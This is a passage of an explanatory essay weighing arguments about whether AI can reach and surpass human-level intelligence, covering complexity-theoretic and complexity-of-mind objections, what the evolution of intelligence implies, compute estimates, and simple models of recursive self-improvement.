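The argument's weak point is that it substitutes puzzle data for human data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, a rebuttal published in the same journal as the original article, Guerzhoy (2024) notes that the argument uses the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ in two ways. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is any distribution that a fast program could generate samples from. A method might learn from human data but fail on the puzzle's data, and the puzzle would not rule out such a method.

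The proof works if one instead requires *M* to succeed on every such distribution, but it then shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is more restricted than that. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess, which excludes most of the patterns a learner would otherwise have to consider.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would make tasks that machines can already do intractable, because nothing in its mathematics is specific to human behaviour. One could replace "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection on which neural networks have worked well since 2012, or even with telling bright images from dark ones.

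Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair their argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones designed to be impossible to learn from their results, such as those used in encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, because they can hold so little in memory at once. They can do more with pen and paper, but their written steps would then be part of the data and would make learning easier. Hiding the steps or a secret key would make the problem hard again, but only in an uninteresting way, because being unable to guess a secret key would not make a machine less human-like.

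The rebuttal defeats the proof but, as Guerzhoy says, does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) discusses a similar result, a 1992 theorem that finding the right settings for a neural network with only three units can be intractable in the worst case. Engineers train far larger networks every day because the cases they meet are not the worst ones, but the theorem still shows that training may not find good settings even when they exist. Modern encryption relies on problems that are hard in practice, so the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in denying that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI. But someone would have to show that learning human behaviour is one of those problems.

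There is also some evidence that a physical process can produce human-like intelligence in a feasible amount of time. Guerzhoy argues that the Earth is a physical system that produced beings who use language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible amount of time, then either an extraordinarily unlikely event happened here, or computer scientists are wrong in their widely held but unproven belief that many problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. A possible reply comes from a debate about how proteins fold. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* objects that evolution was a search that ran for billions of years in an astronomical number of organisms at once, rather than a fast algorithm. Evolution's success therefore does not show that engineers can succeed quickly. Children are a better example, because each of them learns to behave as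 people do within two decades and from limited experience. But they start with a brain that evolution shaped, which suggests that finding a good starting point is as much of the difficulty as learning from it.

#### Human-like and human-level

Even a valid proof of the theorem would not have ruled out superintelligence. The theorem concerns an engineer who has only samples of human behaviour, and whose program succeeds when it does what a person might do. A machine that outperforms people often does something else, as AlphaGo did when it played moves that surprised professionals. Current models also learn from scored attempts at tasks, and an emulation project would start from the structure of a brain, so neither relies on samples of human behaviour alone.

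### The claim that the mind is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject an earlier step of the emulation argument. They accept that the brain is physical, but deny that anyone could simulate it well enough. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that no mathematics we have can adequately model a complex system such as the brain or the weather. The parts of such a system change one another, energy constantly flows through it, and its behaviour depends on a context that nobody can specify in advance, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour. They think scientists can model parts of it, for limited purposes and short periods, but not the whole.

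Much of this description is plausible. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a particular day months ahead, and nobody can predict a long conversation. But emulating a system does not require predicting exactly what it will do. A weather model run for a simulated year will get almost every day wrong and still produce realistic storms and seasons. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that the errors in a simulated brain would make it stupid, which is much harder than showing that they would make it different from the original. The theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had raised a similar objection to Chalmers, that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that he saw little reason to think that the processes behind intelligence would remain too complex for centuries.

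Engineers also may not need a model of the mind. Another critic, Igor Aleksander, claimed that designing a machine more intelligent than people requires a complete understanding of human psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning can work very differently from human intelligence. The mathematics in a learning program describes how to adjust the program, and the adjustments can produce abilities that no one knows how to describe in equations.

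In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith argued that it is mathematically impossible for a computer to master human dialogue well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both. In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test with five-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a human persona. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly ask for a longer test, but their argument gave no reason to expect machines to get even this far, and it sets no specific point at which they should stop.

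### What is possible in principle and what present methods can reach

The objections have very different targets. The table shows what each would rule out if it were correct.

| Objection | Matching human performance with any artificial system | Doing so on an ordinary computer | Doing so by learning from human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas: people can see truths that no machine can prove | Yes | Yes | Yes |
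| Penrose: the brain uses non-computable quantum processes | No | Yes | Yes, on an ordinary computer |
| Dreyfus: skill does not consist of following rules | No | Only for programs built from explicit rules | No |
| Searle and Block: performance is not understanding | No | No | No |
| Van Rooij and colleagues: the search for the program is intractable | No | No, if engineers build it in another way | Yes |
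| Landgrebe and Smith: no mathematics can model the mind | Only if building it requires such a model | Yes | Yes |

Most current scepticism belongs in the last column. Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments against language models and found that surprisingly many were about what a system can learn from a feasible amount of data, even when they sounded like claims about what machines can ever do. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that human-level AI needs an internal model of how the world works, which language models lack. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce one. If LeCun is right, developers need other data or designs, but the emulation argument is unaffected.

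The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" is partly about what the models can do. Guerzhoy reads it as likening them to much older programs that choose each word based only on a fixed number of preceding words. Those programs could not add two numbers of arbitrary length, however much text they trained on. This limit applies to language models only as far as the comparison is accurate.

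Supporters of the emulation argument can also be sceptical about present methods. The Decoder reports that Sutskever indicated in late 2024, months before the Toronto speech, that the established way of scaling up AI had reached its limits and that the field needed new approaches. This is consistent with believing that AI will one day do everything people can do. The brain shows that matter can be organised to think as people do, but not which research programme will achieve this or how long it will take.

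## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about building it

The human brain is evidence that a thinking machine is possible, and its evolution may also show how hard one is to build. Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan or any understanding. Engineers can plan, test ideas on purpose and correct their mistakes, so it seems they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

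### The argument from a blind process

The roboticist Moravec made an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He thought that evolution and technology face similar limits. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and build large things out of smaller ones, so anything that has evolved cannot be impossibly difficult to design. He compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, aircraft far surpassed these animals.

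Moravec thought that AI mainly lacked computing power and that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which is in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, a reader doubted that then-current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. The flight analogy does not settle this disagreement, because birds showed that flight was possible but not which ideas its inventors were missing.

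Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then so can we, before long. He then added "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck has to reject the first. Chalmers still found the first premise plausible, but luck is hard to rule out because there is only one known case of evolution producing human-level intelligence.

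### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that people tend to run together. The argument from problem difficulty goes as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then building a machine with human-level intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
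4. If engineers do not face extreme difficulty, they will probably succeed before too long.

Here "not hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the "hard" scenario, no such path exists and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

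Shulman and Bostrom accept premise 1 and are willing to grant premise 4. Premise 3 needs support from outside the argument, because we can't infer from evolution's success how good engineers are. Assuming engineers are too capable would also make the argument pointless, since very good engineers could solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Shulman gives precedents in his slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, where he lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as easier for modern societies than for evolution. He treats the difficulty of evolving something as an upper limit on the difficulty of designing it.

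The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but does not rely on ingenuity. It replaces premises 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. Engineers could then breed programs by variation and selection until some reached human-level intelligence. The advantage of this version is that one can try to estimate how much computing it would take.

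### The computing needed to rerun evolution

Shulman and Bostrom count only nervous systems, since engineers have no need to reinvent cells or digestion. They start with about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive at any time and assume each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>. That gives 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Humans add little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> of them, with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> neurons altogether.

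The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail. The last is speed. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life did. The required rate is therefore

$$10^{25}\ \text{neurons} \times c \times 10^{9}$$

where $c$ is the number of operations per second that one neuron needs at normal speed.

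| Model of the neuron | $c$ | Operations per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| High-level model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Realistic neuron divided into many compartments | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> |

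Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The top fits their inputs, but the bottom appears to be a mistake, because even the neuron model that needs the least computation gives 10<sup>34</sup>, a thousand times more.

Correcting the mistake strengthens their conclusion that a century of further progress in computer hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. A century at that pace gives about 15 tenfold increases, which would just reach the printed figure of 10<sup>31</sup> but fall a thousand times short of the corrected figure of 10<sup>34</sup>.

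Running at 10<sup>34</sup> operations per second for a year comes to about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Other estimates are close. In an influential report on when transformative AI might arrive, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. In an unpolished draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt worked from energy instead of neurons and got upper limits of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup>.

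By comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even the least demanding simulation of evolution would need roughly 600 trillion times as many. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. At that rate, training runs would reach the required size in about 21 years with the simplest neuron model and about 35 with the most detailed. But the growth so far has come partly from spending more money on more chips, and it would have to continue through at least a 600-trillion-fold increase.

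The true requirement could be much higher or much lower. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that a simulated animal also needs a simulated environment, which could add many orders of magnitude to the requirement. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this and thought that a simple artificial environment, designed to reward abstract reasoning, would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also expected large savings, because natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of it acts on other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In some environments it even selects against intelligence, since a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature.

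They could not say whether the savings would come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on which it is. Even the rerun that needs the least computation would take about 15 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training. A saving of 5 would leave that rerun far out of reach, while with a saving of 25 a company could already run it many times over.

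Cotra used the evolution figure only as an upper limit, alongside five other comparisons with biology. Even so, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her overall forecast was about twenty years too late.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates assume that rerunning evolution once would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a thousand, engineers might have to rerun evolution about a thousand times. So both versions of the argument need premise 2, and the obvious evidence for it, that intelligence evolved on Earth, is weaker than it looks.

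Shulman explains why by comparing intelligence with biological sonar, which bats and dolphins use. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, so its presence here is evidence that evolving it is not that hard. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers.

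Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and two hypotheses initially seem equally likely. Under "Easy", 500 of the planets produce a civilisation, while under "Hard" only one does. For simplicity, every civilisation has the same number of people.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 500 | 1 |
| Share of observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
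| Probability under the self-sampling assumption | 50% | 50% |
| Probability when one adds the self-indication assumption | 99.8% | 0.2% |

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some reference class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Every such being will find that intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so this finding doesn't change the odds. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers in your situation. There are 500 times as many under "Easy", so the odds become 500 to 1 in its favour.

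The self-indication assumption would rescue premise 2, but it has strange implications. With Shulman and Bostrom's figure of one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, it would favour the view that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that even evidence of a trillion trillion to one against it would make almost no difference. It also implies that anyone who starts by giving any chance at all to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us should become certain that it does. The self-sampling assumption avoids these results, but its implications can depend on which reference class one picks.

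Another response is that the selection effect does not cancel the evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises work in which the astronomer Daniel Whitmire argues this about the origin of life. He says we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it appeared, even though we know that it did. In the example above, the chance that Earth would produce a civilisation is 50% on "Easy" and 0.1% on "Hard", so the odds are again 500 to 1. But nobody picked Earth in advance. If the one success on "Hard" had happened on another planet, its inhabitants would draw the same conclusion about their own world.

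### Octopuses and crows

Even under the self-sampling assumption, facts about evolution are informative if they did not have to be true for us to exist. The best example is the existence of clever animals outside our line of ancestry. Suppose 90% of civilisations would share their planet with such animals if complex learning were easy to evolve, and 1% if it were hard. Finding them on Earth would then favour the easy hypothesis by 90 to 1.

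The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, memory and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, returns to its den several times, then comes out and pulls the cork.

Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are at least as impressive. Without training, one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Research quoted in DeLong's *Hoisted from the Archives* indicates that birds and mammals evolved their brain regions for complex cognition independently, and that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much of what a chimpanzee does with a 400-gram one.

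These cases make it unlikely that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck, but such luck could have come at two other points. One is the step from animals like these to people, which happened only once as far as we know. That may be weak evidence of luck, because the first species to develop technology would tend to keep others from following. The other is the early nervous system that all these animals inherited, whose design might by chance have been unusually easy to extend.

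Luck at an earlier stage, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, would matter much less for AI, because engineers already have computers and do not have to start from chemistry. Luck in the early design of nervous systems would matter more, although Shulman points out that scientists can study simple nervous systems and so might copy whatever made them special.

Improving an animal's brain, such as an octopus's, might also never produce general intelligence. Chess programs beat people at chess, but nobody could turn one into a general intelligence by improving it.

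### Hard steps and the timing of human origins

The date at which people appeared is another clue. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that human evolution had taken roughly as long as the Earth could remain habitable, to within a factor of about two. He compared three possibilities for how long intelligence typically takes to evolve:

- *Much less time than a planet has.* We should then have appeared early in the Earth's history, and we did not.
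- *About as long as a planet has.* This would be a coincidence, because the biology of brains has nothing to do with the lifetime of a star.
- *Much longer than a planet has.* Nearly all planets would fail, but the few that succeeded would have to do so before time ran out, and most likely quite late.

Carter chose the last option. His argument assumes that unrelated timescales rarely match. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests this on radioactive materials and finds that only 38 of about 3,000 half-lives fall between a tenth of a year and ten years.

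Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually takes too long to evolve, it must depend on one or more "hard steps", each of which would on average take longer than the habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks by trial and error within one hour, when we hear only about the people who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours, or even a million years, opens about as quickly as one that takes ten hours. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from when it happened.

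It does say something about how many there were. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in a time $t$ grows as $t^n$. So among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that have succeeded by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

Recent estimates suggest the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If intelligent life required three hard steps, 51% of the planets that produced it would do so at least this early. With seven steps the figure is 21%, and with twenty it is about 1%, so it is very unlikely that hundreds of lucky breakthroughs were needed. Hard steps would also tend to be spread out over billions of years, so Shulman and Bostrom conclude that probably no more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

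This evidence is mixed for AI. It suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve, but also that the last stage of its evolution in humans did not require a long series of lucky changes in brain design.

#### The reassessment

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. It examines the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The record does fit the hard-steps model quite well. Each candidate seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest.

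But something might seem to have happened only once for other reasons. Evidence of the other times may have disappeared. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba that had done it separately about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first success may also have prevented later ones. Early life used up or changed the conditions in which it arose, and our species may have driven out other human species that were evolving similar intelligence.

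Mills and colleagues also have an answer to Carter's question of why we arrived so late. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level of oxygen. The atmosphere reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history so far had passed. On this account, too little oxygen delayed human-level intelligence, which may have evolved fairly quickly once there was enough.

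This would help the evolutionary argument, because a delay caused by a lack of oxygen is not evidence of how hard it is to design a mind. Even if the rise of oxygen was a rare piece of luck, which Mills and colleagues do not rule out, engineers would not have to repeat it.

The oxygen explanation is stronger for humans than for the other steps. Nobody knows how much oxygen the first animals needed, and a lack of oxygen cannot explain when life or photosynthesis began. Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not falsified it. If they are right, telescopes should find that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets.

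*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that their paper has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", a model by Hanson and others of how civilisations spread through space.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, reply that the genetic code and symbolic language really were hard steps. Each needs both a code and something that can interpret it, and neither is useful without the other. In living cells, the genes contain the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads to a stable combination of code and interpreter. They describe this as a conjecture, and it does not yield an estimate of how often evolution succeeds. But if they are right about language, there was a hard step between clever animals and people, and crows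 and octopuses provide no evidence about that step.

### Learning from text instead of evolving

Chalmers listed machine learning and artificial evolution as separate routes to AI, and developers took the machine learning route. Today's leading systems learned mostly from text written by people, whose minds had already evolved. The systems themselves did not evolve from simple beginnings in a simulated world.

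This makes premise 2 much less important. Even if human intelligence was a fluke that happens on one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, it has happened here, and humans have produced an enormous amount of writing to learn from. Developers who use that writing do not need evolution to be repeatable, so the selection effect is no objection to their approach. If language was the hard step, training on text lets them skip it.

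For the same reason, the success of language models is not evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Someone who opens a safe with a combination they found written down doesn't learn how long it would have taken to guess. The models' success also doesn't confirm that engineers can find human-level intelligence without help, as premise 3 requires, because the engineers who built them had help.

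The computing figures can also be read in two ways. Grok 4's training took about one 600-trillionth of the operations in the lowest estimate for rerunning evolution. Natural selection may be extremely wasteful, or Grok 4's training text may have supplied much of what evolution had to discover. Systems that learn without human examples would help distinguish these explanations. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. However, a game has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily play millions of practice games. Evolution had no comparable test of general intelligence, and engineers don't have one either.

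Text may also leave out much about the abilities people are born with, such as a child's ability to learn from a handful of examples, because it mostly records what people thought and said. If current systems lack some of these abilities, there is still some reason to think engineers could build them, since evolution produced them without guidance. This argument doesn't extend to abilities beyond the human level, because evolution has produced no example of those.

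## Why AI could pass the human level, and what would limit it

Nobody has observed an intelligence far beyond the human level, so the case that AI could become one has to rest on how people build AI and on what computers can do that brains cannot.

### Methods with room for improvement

Chalmers calls a way of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems as a result. He breaks down his extension premise, that AI+ would soon follow human-level AI, into three steps:

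1. If there is human-level AI, it will come from an extendible method.
2. If it comes from an extendible method, we will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. The usual method is to have a baby, and as Chalmers remarks, better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, though emulated researchers on fast computers might find a method that is. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm, enlarge the network or train it for longer.

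It is not obvious why a system that learns only to predict what people write would become much better than the best of those people. Training a system by scoring its attempts avoids this problem, because a program can recognise a winning game or a valid proof even if no person has ever produced it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the premise needs only a small extension, from the human level to just above it. That extension would be impossible only if human intelligence were close to the maximum, or at a point where any small change would reduce it, or exactly at the limit of what human designers can create. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. The uneven abilities of AI systems are another reason to doubt them, because by the time a system's weakest abilities reached the human level, many of its others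 would already be far above it.

### What digital systems can do that brains cannot

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow as computers get faster. A language model can take in several books in seconds. More computing power can make a system think faster, or let it follow many lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet. Operators can move a system to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running. They can also copy it exactly, so a company that has trained one expert model can run as many copies as its computers can handle. The copies can share what they learn.

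The AI pioneer Hinton explains how this sharing works in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* A neural network's knowledge consists of its weights, the numerical strengths of its connections. Thousands of identical copies of a network can each train on different data and compute how their weights should change. They then all apply the average of these changes, so each copy learns from all the data. Brains cannot do this because no two have the same wiring, so a useful change to a connection in one brain has no counterpart in another. People have to teach one another instead, which is slow.

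In CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, so a person would have to talk for about 800 years to convey that much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of what the copies exchange is repetitive or random, whereas a single sentence can sum up years of work. Still, sharing on this scale helps explain how a language model can contain far more knowledge than any one person has.

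Hinton also points out that a brain uses very little power because it exploits the quirks of its own hardware, but its knowledge dies with it. The same digital network can run on any number of machines, although digital computers need much more energy and very precise manufacturing. According to a University of Toronto news story by Kalvapalle (2024), Hinton came to think that digital intelligence is probably "a better form of intelligence than us" because it is better at sharing knowledge.

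That overstates the advantage. This kind of sharing happens mainly in training. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and the problem of getting systems to keep learning from their work is still unsolved. A system that knows more also won't necessarily have better ideas.

Speed and numbers could matter a great deal even if nobody found a better way of thinking than the brain's. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in five years, which would mean working about 160 million times as fast as all of them together. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs.

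### Four routes beyond the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new methods, collectives and recursive improvement. Developers could follow all four at once.

Scaling means using larger models, more data and more computing power, and it is the easiest route to forecast. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware, by multiplying three yearly trends:

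$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | What would have to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | Six decades of steady improvement in hardware |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | A decade of rapidly rising investment |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times | A decade of reductions in the computing needed for a given result |

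They round the total down to tenfold a year, or 10 billion-fold over a decade. The spending trend cannot last that long. If companies now spent $100 billion a year on hardware, the trend would have them spending about $950 trillion a year in ten years, roughly eight times current annual world economic output.

If spending stopped growing, the other two factors, hardware and algorithms, would still multiply to 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of 4. At that rate, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. The figure for algorithms is less certain than the one for hardware. It comes from measuring how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, and some estimates for recent models are 6 rather than 3.

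The main uncertainty about scaling is how much ability extra computing would add. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold growth in effective compute each year produces only steady progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth makes ability increase exponentially. Past results have often predicted well how larger models would perform, but the patterns sometimes break down.

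New methods may be necessary even to reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current method of training a network, refining it and then freezing its weights is not enough. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, better handling of very long tasks and more reliable decision-making. These abilities might be added gradually to today's systems, or they might require a completely different design. This route is the hardest to predict because nobody can forecast such a discovery.

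Groups of AI systems could pass the human level even if individual systems stopped improving at about the level of a typical person. Operators could organise millions of them like a company or a research field. Human organisations need layers of managers because people can communicate with only a few others at a time, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. However, human groups benefit from members with different knowledge and skills, which copies of one model may lack. Nobody yet knows how much more a million copies could do than a few hundred, or which kinds of problem they could usefully divide up.

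The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, or produce proofs, tools and data from which later systems learn. They can also specialise, which makes a group more efficient and frees resources for further specialists. Genewein and colleagues compare these to genetic evolution, culture and the division of labour among people. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. Recursive improvement could accelerate enormously or soon fade out, and there is no precedent from which to forecast its course.

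### When better AI leads to faster progress

Chalmers bases his amplification premise, that AI++ would follow AI+, on recursive improvement. The premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor that is better by at least the same margin, the series eventually reaches AI++.

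The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++. It could also be about programming ability instead of intelligence in general, provided that better programmers could create still better ones and that other important abilities improved along with it.

If the thesis fails, the series can stall. Suppose a 10% improvement allows a further improvement of only 5%, which allows one of 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they add up to only about 21%.

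A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the argument, in which a "superteacher" is better than any existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the brain probably limits what teaching can achieve. AI design may not have the same limits, but the parody shows that whether a feedback loop leads to an explosion also depends on how much each round adds.

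A simple model makes this exact. Let $S$ be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let $R$ be all the research done so far. Suppose that AI systems now do all the research:

$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and $r$ is the number of times $S$ doubles when accumulated research doubles. The time between doublings then changes as follows:

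1. For $S$ to double, $R$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$.
2. Each doubling of $S$ therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the previous one.
3. AI systems do that research twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r} / 2 = 2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the previous one.

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one | Time for ten doublings |
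|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

Progress slows when $r$ is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. With $r = 2$, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 3.4 years. This is physically impossible, so the model must stop being accurate at some point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a more realistic course, in which growth accelerates for a while and then settles into a steady exponential at machine speed. It also warns that very narrow improvement loops would soon stop producing gains. For example, an AI agent could repeatedly redesign the software around it, but would probably not get far without changes to its underlying model.

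### Current estimates of r

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, reviews the evidence. The main estimates it reports come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed in this range after AI took over all AI research, and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

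Much depends on where $r$ lies in that range. In the simple model, the rate of progress is proportional to $S^{1-1/r}$. For progress to become ten times as fast, software would have to improve about 130-fold if $r$ is 1.9, but a millionfold if $r$ is 1.2. At the low end of the range, progress can therefore accelerate dramatically only if software can still improve enormously.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the pace of research is eventually limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each. Each part has its own version of $r$,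 and both must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration.

Tadepalli's central estimate of $r$ is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he varied the inputs within their uncertainty, an intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. That 49% includes cases in which progress barely accelerates. With $r$ at 1.07, for example, each doubling in the simple model would take 96% as long as the one before. The biggest gap in the evidence is how fast efficiency improves, and existing estimates of this differ by a factor of ten.

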